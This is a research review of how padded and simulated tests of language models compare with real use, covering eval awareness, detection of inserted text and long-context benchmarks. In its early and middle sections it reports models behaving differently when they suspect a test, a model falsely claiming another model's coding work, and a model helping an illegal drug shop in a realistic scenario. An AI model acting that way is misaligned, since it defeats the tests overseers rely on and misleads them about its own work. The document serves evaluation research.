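Models resist inserted text more when it is harmful, but they don't necessarily recognize that they didn't write it. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8 percent of the insertions in its reasoning, compared with 48.7 percent on the harmless questions. But its balanced accuracy at detecting insertions fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it typically attributed the text to a leading question or its own earlier mistake.

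This complicates tests that place a model in the middle of harmful work. The researchers gave models 500 artificial transcripts in which an agent did things such as sabotaging research, and let each model take the next step. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the harm in about 94 percent of cases. Opus 4.5, when asked afterward, denied having written the earlier turns 88 percent of the time. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really done such things, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny turns it had written. A model that stops may be well behaved, or it may have recognized that the history isn't its own, in which case the test doesn't show what it would do after starting the harm itself.

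### Style, success and formatting

Detection and resistance depend on different features of the inserted text. When another model rephrased the text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, while resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against the model's usual choice rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times as high, depending on the model.

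Imitating the model's style hides most insertions. After the researchers showed the writer of the inserted text five of the model's own replies, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent.

In records of agents' work, models also rely on signs that have little to do with who did the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini claimed one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful repairs, writing "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned most of its own successful work.

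Formatting can mislead models too. When the testing software reloaded saved conversations, it added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. People reading the transcripts couldn't see the tags, but Opus 4.5 could, and it cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Leaving the tags in changed its answers about chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. For the 47 coding transcripts, the rate moved 8.5 points in the other direction, a difference of only four transcripts.

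Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80 percent on coding work and 52 percent on chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41 and 74 percent. A tester who compares a model's own history with another model's therefore has to match the two for length, formatting and how successful the work was. Otherwise, the comparison may measure the model's reaction to a stray tag.

### Simulated conversations compared with real ones

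Even when a model writes all its own turns, the rest of the conversation can look artificial. In Anthropic's testing tool Petri, a second model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues compared such simulations with real conversations in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).

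In each comparison, the tested model read one simulated transcript and one real one and judged which was more realistic. The real transcripts were 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and 20 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picked the simulation. If it couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50 percent. Two other models rated how clearly the tested model remarked on being tested.

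Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making the simulations more realistic. In one, critique refinement, the simulating model drafts four versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticizes each version twice and then picks the most realistic. The table shows the realism win rates with and without this step in 149 scenarios.

| Tested model | Ordinary simulation | With critique refinement |
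|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Remarks about testing became rarer for all four models, although GPT-5.5 had made very few to begin with.

The second method runs the tested model inside real coding software, so that its instructions and tool descriptions match those in ordinary use. In coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 percent and GPT-5.5's from 0.1 to 3 percent. It didn't reduce remarks about testing.

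The win rate probably overstates how much a model suspects in an ordinary run, because the model compares two transcripts side by side and knows from the question that realism is at issue. The model's suspicious remarks probably understate it. In an earlier version of critique refinement, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for these remarks fell from 19 percent of the scale to under 1 percent, but it still picked the real transcript 89 percent of the time. So a test that draws no suspicious remarks can still be easy to tell from real use.

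Subject matter explains some of the low win rates, since real coding sessions seldom involve a chance to sabotage a competitor. To remove that clue, the researchers started simulations with the first message from 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with the original session. Even with the better of the two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the simulation less than 20 percent of the time, so something other than the task must have distinguished the simulations from the real sessions.

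### Whether padding gives a test away

None of these experiments compares how often a model suspects a test after long irrelevant filler with how often it does after an equally long history of its own. Either could plausibly cause more suspicion.

Padding could reveal a test because people rarely put 100,000 random tokens or a stack of unrelated essays before a request. It could also hide a test, because neutral filler may make small clues harder for the model to notice, just as it makes safety classifiers miss harmful passages.

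*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used a design that could help separate these effects. The researchers randomly varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces, including whether the environment had substantial content irrelevant to the task, and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. Because each feature varied independently, they could estimate its effect on unsanctioned behavior, such as suppressing a message. The four largest effects came from instructions and conflicts over goals, and filler wasn't among them. But the study varied only whether filler was present, so it can't show how the effect changes between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

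Evidence on length by itself is indirect. Ahlqvist and colleagues also let some simulations run for many more turns, with several attempts at the same scenario. The attempts they selected were three to five times as long as ordinary simulations but, for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, looked no more realistic. The researchers suggest that length could be the reason. However, critique refinement also made conversations longer, raising the share of GPT-5.5's simulations that reached the 30-turn limit from 18 to 72 percent, and these simulations looked more realistic. Length therefore can't be decisive when the added turns belong to the scenario, but unrelated essays used as padding don't belong to it.

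*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes tests of open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. Most models almost never mentioned a test, and awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. If the same holds for padded tests, a strange request would arouse suspicion after any kind of filler, and replacing essays with a realistic history would help only a little.

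A tester could check whether padding makes a conversation look like a test by placing the same request after padding essays and after a real history of equal length, then making two copies of each run. The tester would let one copy continue and, in the other, ask the model whether the conversation looks like a test. Separate copies keep the question from influencing the model's behavior in the run that continues.

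### Recognition without a change in behavior

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. Claude 3 Opus gave the answer about pizza toppings despite suspecting a test, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed many insertions that it could identify when asked. In such cases h₁ and h₀ may be equal, which would make the test result accurate even if the model often recognized the test. But a model has little reason to behave differently under observation when it is copying a sentence or choosing a type of game, so these examples are weak evidence about how models respond to harmful requests.

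Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This suggests that recognizing tests had been improving its behavior. But the feature might also help the model spot scams in ordinary use, and suppressing it would then remove useful caution.

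Making a test more realistic can also change behavior in either direction. With critique refinement, ratings of concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Reduced suspicion could have caused these changes, but so could differences in the scenarios themselves. In one scenario, the tested model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary version states this outright, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the instructions resemble those of a normal shop and the user writes like a normal customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for vendors and returned a ranked table, then stopped a turn later. It may have been less suspicious that it was being tested, or slower to see that the request was harmful.

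A model can also behave differently in tests and real use without ever mentioning a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until they detected no more mentions of testing. The model still used type hints more often in test-like contexts, by 7 percentage points, and a second model kept a gap of 65.3 points. Because the researchers had trained the gap into these models, the result shows only that the gap can remain without mentions of testing, not how often such gaps arise in ordinary models.

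*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could distinguish test contexts from real use by the internal activity of every model examined, whether or not the model mentioned a test. It scores models' remarks from 0 to 3, where 2 means explicit awareness and 3 means that the model adapts its strategy. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 and reserves the top score for awareness that clearly shapes the model's behavior. An average on either scale combines recognition of the test with its effect on behavior, so a tester can't use it to work out how far behavior in a padded test differs from real behavior. That requires separate measurements of how often the model recognizes the test and how much its behavior changes when it does.

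## How well test scores predict results on natural material

Padding can change how hard a task is and whether a model treats it as a possible test. Researchers can measure how much this matters in practice by comparing the same models' results on an artificial test and a realistic one. Several groups have compared models' ability this way.

Developers have relied heavily on artificial tests. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how developers had evaluated twelve long-context models and methods. For eleven of the twelve, they had used synthetic tasks, in which a script generates the answers or plants them in the text. For GPT-4 and Qwen2, these were the only long-context tests *HELMET* listed.

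### Synthetic tasks compared with applications

HELMET is a benchmark with seven categories of task. One is synthetic recall, which includes three tasks from RULER, and the other six imitate applications.

| Category | What the model does | What fills the context |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Answers a question | The passage with the answer among others that a search system returned |
| Citations | Answers a question and cites its sources | The top search results from Wikipedia |
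| Re-ranking | Sorts passages by relevance | Web passages, some relevant and some not |
| Learning from examples | Works out how to label new questions | Labeled examples, with numbers as labels |
| Document questions | Answers questions about a book or script | The document, cut off at the end to fit |
| Summaries | Summarizes a novel or a legal case | The documents, cut off at the end to fit |

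Yen and colleagues tested 59 models. For 35 of them, all trained to follow instructions, they calculated how similarly two tasks rank the models at 128,000 tokens. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tasks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

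| Test | Citations | Re-ranking | Document questions | Summaries | Learning from examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamradt's needle test | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| RULER, distracting needles | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| RULER, all tasks | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Search results | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Kamradt's test has the lowest average correlation with results on natural material. Most models found either nearly every needle or almost none, so the test couldn't separate the many models at the top. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both had perfect needle scores at 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4o scored 44.3 on citations and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9. Adding distracting needles spread the scores out and raised the correlation with summarization scores from 0.72 to 0.87. Tests built from search results had the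 highest average correlation, and predicted results on document questions especially well.

Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks predict real-world performance poorly. But the applications don't predict one another much better. In HELMET's figures, the five applications in the table's columns have an average pairwise correlation of 0.66, slightly below the needle test's average of 0.68 with them. Learning from examples accounts for most of the low average. Without it, the other four have an average pairwise correlation of 0.83, while the full RULER set's average correlation with them is 0.81 and the needle test's is 0.74. On this evidence, RULER predicts performance on one of these four applications nearly as well as another of them does.

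Learning from examples seems to require a different ability from synthetic recall. Mistral Nemo scored 14.6 on synthetic recall at 128,000 tokens but 84.0 on learning from examples, close to GPT-4o's 86.3. Unlike a needle test, which depends on a single fact, a context full of labeled examples contains many of each kind, so a model can probably miss most of them and still learn the pattern.

### Overall ability and the loss from length

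Some of the agreement between tests comes from differences in the models' overall ability, not in how well they handle long contexts. A stronger model tends to do better on everything, so almost any two tests will rank models similarly if those differences are large enough.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, tried to separate a model's ability on short inputs from its ability to cope with length. They averaged its scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens to get a base score B, then calculated the relative change at a longer length l:

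LongScore = (S_l − B) / B,

where S_l is the score at that length. The table shows averages over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base score | Average score on long inputs | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The models rank in the same order by average score on long inputs as by base score, with Qwen2.5-14B first, but LongScore ranks that model last. Qwen2.5-14B is still the best choice for someone who needs correct answers on long inputs. LongScore is more useful for studying the effect of length, although it can make a weak model look good because such a model has few points to lose.

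Scores on a padded test and a realistic one can correlate highly even if padding and natural text affect models quite differently. A stricter check would correlate how much each model's score drops as the context gets longer, instead of the raw scores used in HELMET's published correlations.

### LongBioBench, RULER and a sample of twelve

LongBioBench, whose contexts consist entirely of invented biographies, is as artificial as RULER. But Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.853 between its scores and HELMET's for 12 models at 128,000 tokens. They contrast this with a correlation of 0.559, which they describe as the correlation between LongBioBench and RULER, though it could easily be mistaken for the one between RULER and HELMET.

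Twelve models are few for this purpose. To estimate the uncertainty, we can convert each correlation r to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the results back. If both figures come from 12 models, the approximate 95 percent intervals are as follows.

| Correlation of LongBioBench with | Value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET | 0.853 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
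| RULER | 0.559 | −0.02 to 0.86 |

The intervals overlap widely, but that doesn't prove the two correlations are equal, because both come from the same models and their errors are related. A proper comparison would also need RULER's correlation with HELMET for these 12 models.

The two published figures say very little about that missing one. If two correlations a and b share a test, the correlation between the other two tests must lie within

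ab ± √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ).

Correlations of 0.853 and 0.559 allow the correlation between RULER and HELMET scores to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.91. RULER could be almost useless for predicting these models' HELMET scores, or it could predict them better than LongBioBench does.

Even a firmly established correlation with HELMET would not cover most of what happens in deployment. HELMET assembles its own contexts for the tasks involving citations, re-ranking and search results. Its other realistic tasks use natural documents, but the model reads them once and answers. None of its tasks include a history that a model built up through its own actions.

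LongBioBench also shows that success at one task can be a poor predictor of whether a model will decline to answer when information is missing. One of its tests asks for a detail twice, once with the detail in the context and once with it removed, and a model passes only if it answers the first time and declines the second. GPT-4o had the best scores for understanding and reasoning but ranked lower on this test and on citing the right biography. Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B at several stages of its training on long texts. Retrieval improved early in training, but the model got worse at citing sources and at declining when information was missing.

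### Artificial graphs and saturated scores

Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), in *SYNC*, tested whether a harder artificial task better predicts performance on realistic tasks. Their contexts describe networks of 10 to 20 numbered nodes in sentences such as "There is a directed edge from Node 1 to Node 2." Repeated reminders that no node connects to itself separate these sentences, adding length but no useful information. In one task, the model must identify which nodes a given node leads to. In another, it must find the shortest path between two nodes, which requires combining several scattered connections.

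At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 96.0 percent of the first kind of question and 70.7 percent of the second. The researchers then compared 14 models' rankings on these tasks with their rankings on realistic tasks, mostly from HELMET, averaging over lengths of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

| Task | Average correlation with realistic tasks |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.57 |
| Listing connected nodes | 0.56 |
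| RULER needle test with several values | 0.56 |
| Lookup in a list of keys and values | 0.48 |
| Other realistic tasks | 0.51 |

The shortest-path task comes first by only 0.01, which is far too small a lead to support Cao and colleagues' suggestion that realistic tasks may also require models to keep track of intermediate results. With 14 models, a single correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.85. A more secure finding is that results on a thoroughly artificial context can predict results on realistic tasks about as well as those tasks predict each other. Cao and colleagues warn that the correlations vary a lot from task to task, and that nobody should choose a model on SYNC scores alone.

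SYNC also has three tasks in a second kind of context, made up of dictionaries for invented languages. The reported correlations cover two of them, one that requires a single translation step and one that requires several. Models rank very similarly on tasks that share a context, with correlations of 0.95 for the graphs and 0.90 for the dictionaries. Tasks of the same type in different contexts have a correlation of only 0.81. The kind of text seems to affect the ranking at least as much as the kind of question does.

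An easy test can miss even a large difference between two models. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) changed how Llama-3-8B represents the distance between tokens. They trained one version with the standard method and one with their own, both on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the two versions' scores at 64,000 tokens.

| Test | Standard version | CoPE version |
|---|---|---|
| RULER needle test | 99.7 | 99.7 |
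| Search results | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Learning from examples | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Document questions | 7.7 | 15.1 |
| Summaries | 11.1 | 30.9 |

The needle test can't distinguish the two versions, although one scores nearly three times as high on summaries. It also doesn't show how far the standard version's summary score fell from 29.2 at 8,000 tokens as the context grew longer.

The two versions also score almost the same on search tasks. In HELMET, scores on these tasks had a correlation of 0.89 with scores on summarization, and Yen and colleagues recommend them for fast model development. But that correlation comes from 35 models that differ in size, training and design. Developers usually want to know whether a particular change affected one model, and the correlation doesn't guarantee that search tasks will detect it. The CoPE comparison involves a single base model, so it can't show how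 often such a mismatch occurs.

### Answers that models already know

Artificial tests predict results on natural material unevenly, so an obvious alternative is to test on natural documents. These also have problems. One is that a book used in the test may have been in the model's training data.

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share k of the questions and answers the rest correctly at a rate s by reading. Its score is

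k + (1 − k)s.

Suppose a model answers 30 percent of the questions from memory (k) and half of the rest by reading the document (s). It scores 65 percent. If a longer document lowers s from 50 to 20 percent, the score falls to 44 percent. The model's success rate on questions it has to read for has dropped by three fifths, but its score has dropped by only about a third. Memory therefore makes a model look both better at reading and less sensitive to length than it is.

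100-LongBench removes questions that a model can answer without the document, much as the filters in WILDTRACE do. But models have memorized different material, so if testers filter separately for each model, the models answer different questions. If they filter once with a fixed group of models, a newer model may have memorized some of the remaining answers. HELMET replaces the characters' names in its novels, which makes memorized answers less useful but doesn't hide a familiar plot.

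### Length and difficulty that testers cannot set

Natural documents come in whatever lengths they were written. According to Yang and colleagues, a model's average on the older LongBench collection mostly reflects its performance at the most common length. In one set of news articles, the largest group of samples was shorter than 4,000 tokens, and the averages were close to the scores for that group.

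HELMET avoids uneven lengths by cutting every document to the same size, but this means a longer input also contains more of the story. GPT-4o's score on document questions rose from 41.8 at 8,000 tokens to 59.3 at 128,000, probably because the shorter versions often left out the answer. In a padded test, the evidence stays the same and added text can only make the task harder. The two tests' score curves can't be compared directly, because HELMET's combines the benefit of more evidence with the difficulty of more text.

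100-LongBench controls length by combining a real article with others of the same kind in random order. Its contexts are more realistic than essays with a needle inserted, but they are still padded, because removing one article would not change any of the others.

Grading also limits how well any test can predict results on natural material, because long answers are hard to score. One common method, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. On summaries of novels at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.3 and GPT-4o scored 17.0. When Yen and colleagues had GPT-4o check individual claims instead, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.3 and GPT-4o scored 32.9. This meant GPT-4o graded its own summaries as well as Llama's, but the researchers found that its judgments agreed strongly with people's.

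Random grading errors lower the correlation between two tests even if they measure the same ability. The observed correlation is roughly

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the tests' reliabilities, the shares of the variation in scores that come from real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is only 0.67. A correlation of 0.57 with realistic tasks may therefore say as much about noise in those tasks as about the artificial one.

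### Long documents with short evidence

A long natural document doesn't necessarily require a model to use a long context. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They took positions where a model predicted the token correctly and confidently from the full text, hid all but the preceding 32 tokens, and revealed more until the model got it right again. For texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the preceding 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases. Counting only correct predictions favors easy tokens, so the share across all tokens may be lower. But a measure that averages over every token of a book mostly reflects how well a model uses the few sentences before each token.

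Questions about whole documents are more demanding, though often less so than the documents' length suggests. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave models each document either as full text or as files that the model searched with commands to open short excerpts. In the runs shown here, the model's context never exceeded 16,000 tokens when it searched files. When the context reached about 12,000 tokens, the model wrote a recap and continued from it in a fresh context.

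| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5, full text | Claude Opus 4.5, excerpts | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | GPT-5.6 Sol, excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (sets of real documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

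On the three benchmarks with natural documents, reading excerpts worked about as well as reading everything, or better. In at least half of its runs on each benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote no recap, which means that in those runs it answered after collecting less than about 12,000 tokens. These results show that the evidence is short, but the excerpts could still come from distant parts of a document.

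The large gains on RULER are partly misleading for Claude Opus 4.5, because the inputs exceeded its 200,000-token window. AA-LCR is a fairer comparison, since its documents average about 100,000 tokens. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher than Claude when the models were given the full text, but one point lower when they were given excerpts. A company whose software finds excerpts for the model would learn little from the full-text result, even though the documents are real.

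Agent tasks can also produce shorter histories than people expect. Belcak and colleagues found that replacing old history with recaps changed accuracy on six agent benchmarks by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the median full history was only 32,000 tokens for Claude and 18,000 for GPT. The results mostly describe sessions that never became very long, so they can't show how 100,000 tokens of accumulated history would affect performance, even though a few runs exceeded that length.

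### A perfect ranking with the wrong rates

These correlations don't show whether a test's failure rate is accurate. For example, if padding added the same number of failures for each of three models, the correlations would not reflect the increase.

| Model | Accumulated histories | Padded histories |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% |
| B | 6% | 16% |
| C | 10% | 20% |

The padded test ranks the three models correctly, but each failure rate is ten points too high. A company that accepts at most 5 percent failures would therefore reject all three, although A meets its requirement on natural material. A fails 40 percent less often than C on the padded test, but 80 percent less often on natural material.

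A tester could subtract the error if it were always ten points, but checking that would require results from accumulated histories, which the padded test was supposed to replace. A constant error is also unlikely for refusals, since padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more harmful tasks and Grok 4 Fast fewer. With only three models, a perfect ranking is weak evidence because it would occur by chance one time in six.

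### A matched test with real sessions

A tester could measure the error directly by comparing the model's results on the same request in different contexts. The test could start with 200 real sessions with that model, recorded with permission and each about 100,000 tokens long.

1. Cut each session right after a randomly chosen request, which becomes the last one. The request that really ended a session is less suitable, because users tend to stop when they have what they want or have given up.
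2. Restore the files and databases to their state at that moment.
3. Write a short recap of the goal, the changes so far and any facts the request depends on, and put it directly before the request in every version.
4. Replace the history before the recap with other text of the same length, keeping one version with the real history.
5. Let the model continue several times from each version, and have graders label the outcomes without seeing which version they came from.

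If the history were swapped for 100,000 tokens of essays without a recap, a request such as "now do the same for the weekly backup" would make no sense, and the model would find changed files with no record of why they changed. Belcak's agents worked from recaps of this kind with little loss of accuracy, so most requests should remain answerable. However, adding the recap means that the version with the real history contains some facts twice, which may make it slightly easier than an ordinary session.

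Besides the real history, the tester could use a session from another user, documents that a search system returned for the request, unrelated essays, and repeated sentences. A run with only the recap and the request would provide a baseline. Running each long version once for 200 sessions would take 100 million input tokens for the first replies, or about $800 at $8 per million tokens. Agents that take many steps would cost considerably more.

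The main result is the difference in failure rate between each artificial version and the real history. If the model fails 6 percent of the time after real histories and 16 percent after essays, 200 sessions would measure that 10-point difference with a margin of error of about 6 points. Measuring the difference between failure rates of 6 and 8 percent with a margin of 2 points would take about 1,250 sessions. Comparing versions of the same session should narrow these margins, because a hard request is hard in every version.

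The tester should also check whether the model fails in the same sessions and in the same way in both versions, because the failure rates can be identical even when the failures themselves are mostly different, as in this invented result.

| Kind of failure | After the real history | After essays |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a fact in the recap | 2% | 7% |
| Uses an outdated value | 5% | 0% |
| Skips a check, as it did earlier in the session | 3% | 0% |
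| Declines to continue | 0% | 3% |
| Total | 10% | 10% |

The essays and the natural material produce the same total loss of 10 points, but only 2 of those points come from the same kind of failure. A developer who relied on the essays would work on recall and unnecessary refusals, but not on outdated values and skipped checks.

To test safety, the tester could replace the last request with a harmful one, or keep ordinary requests and count the times the model oversteps its instructions. Serious harm may be too rare to appear in 200 sessions. If none of n independent sessions contains a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which is 1.5 percent for 200 sessions. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 sessions without a harmful action, and each artificial version needs as many runs before the tester can say that it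 predicts the real rate at that level.
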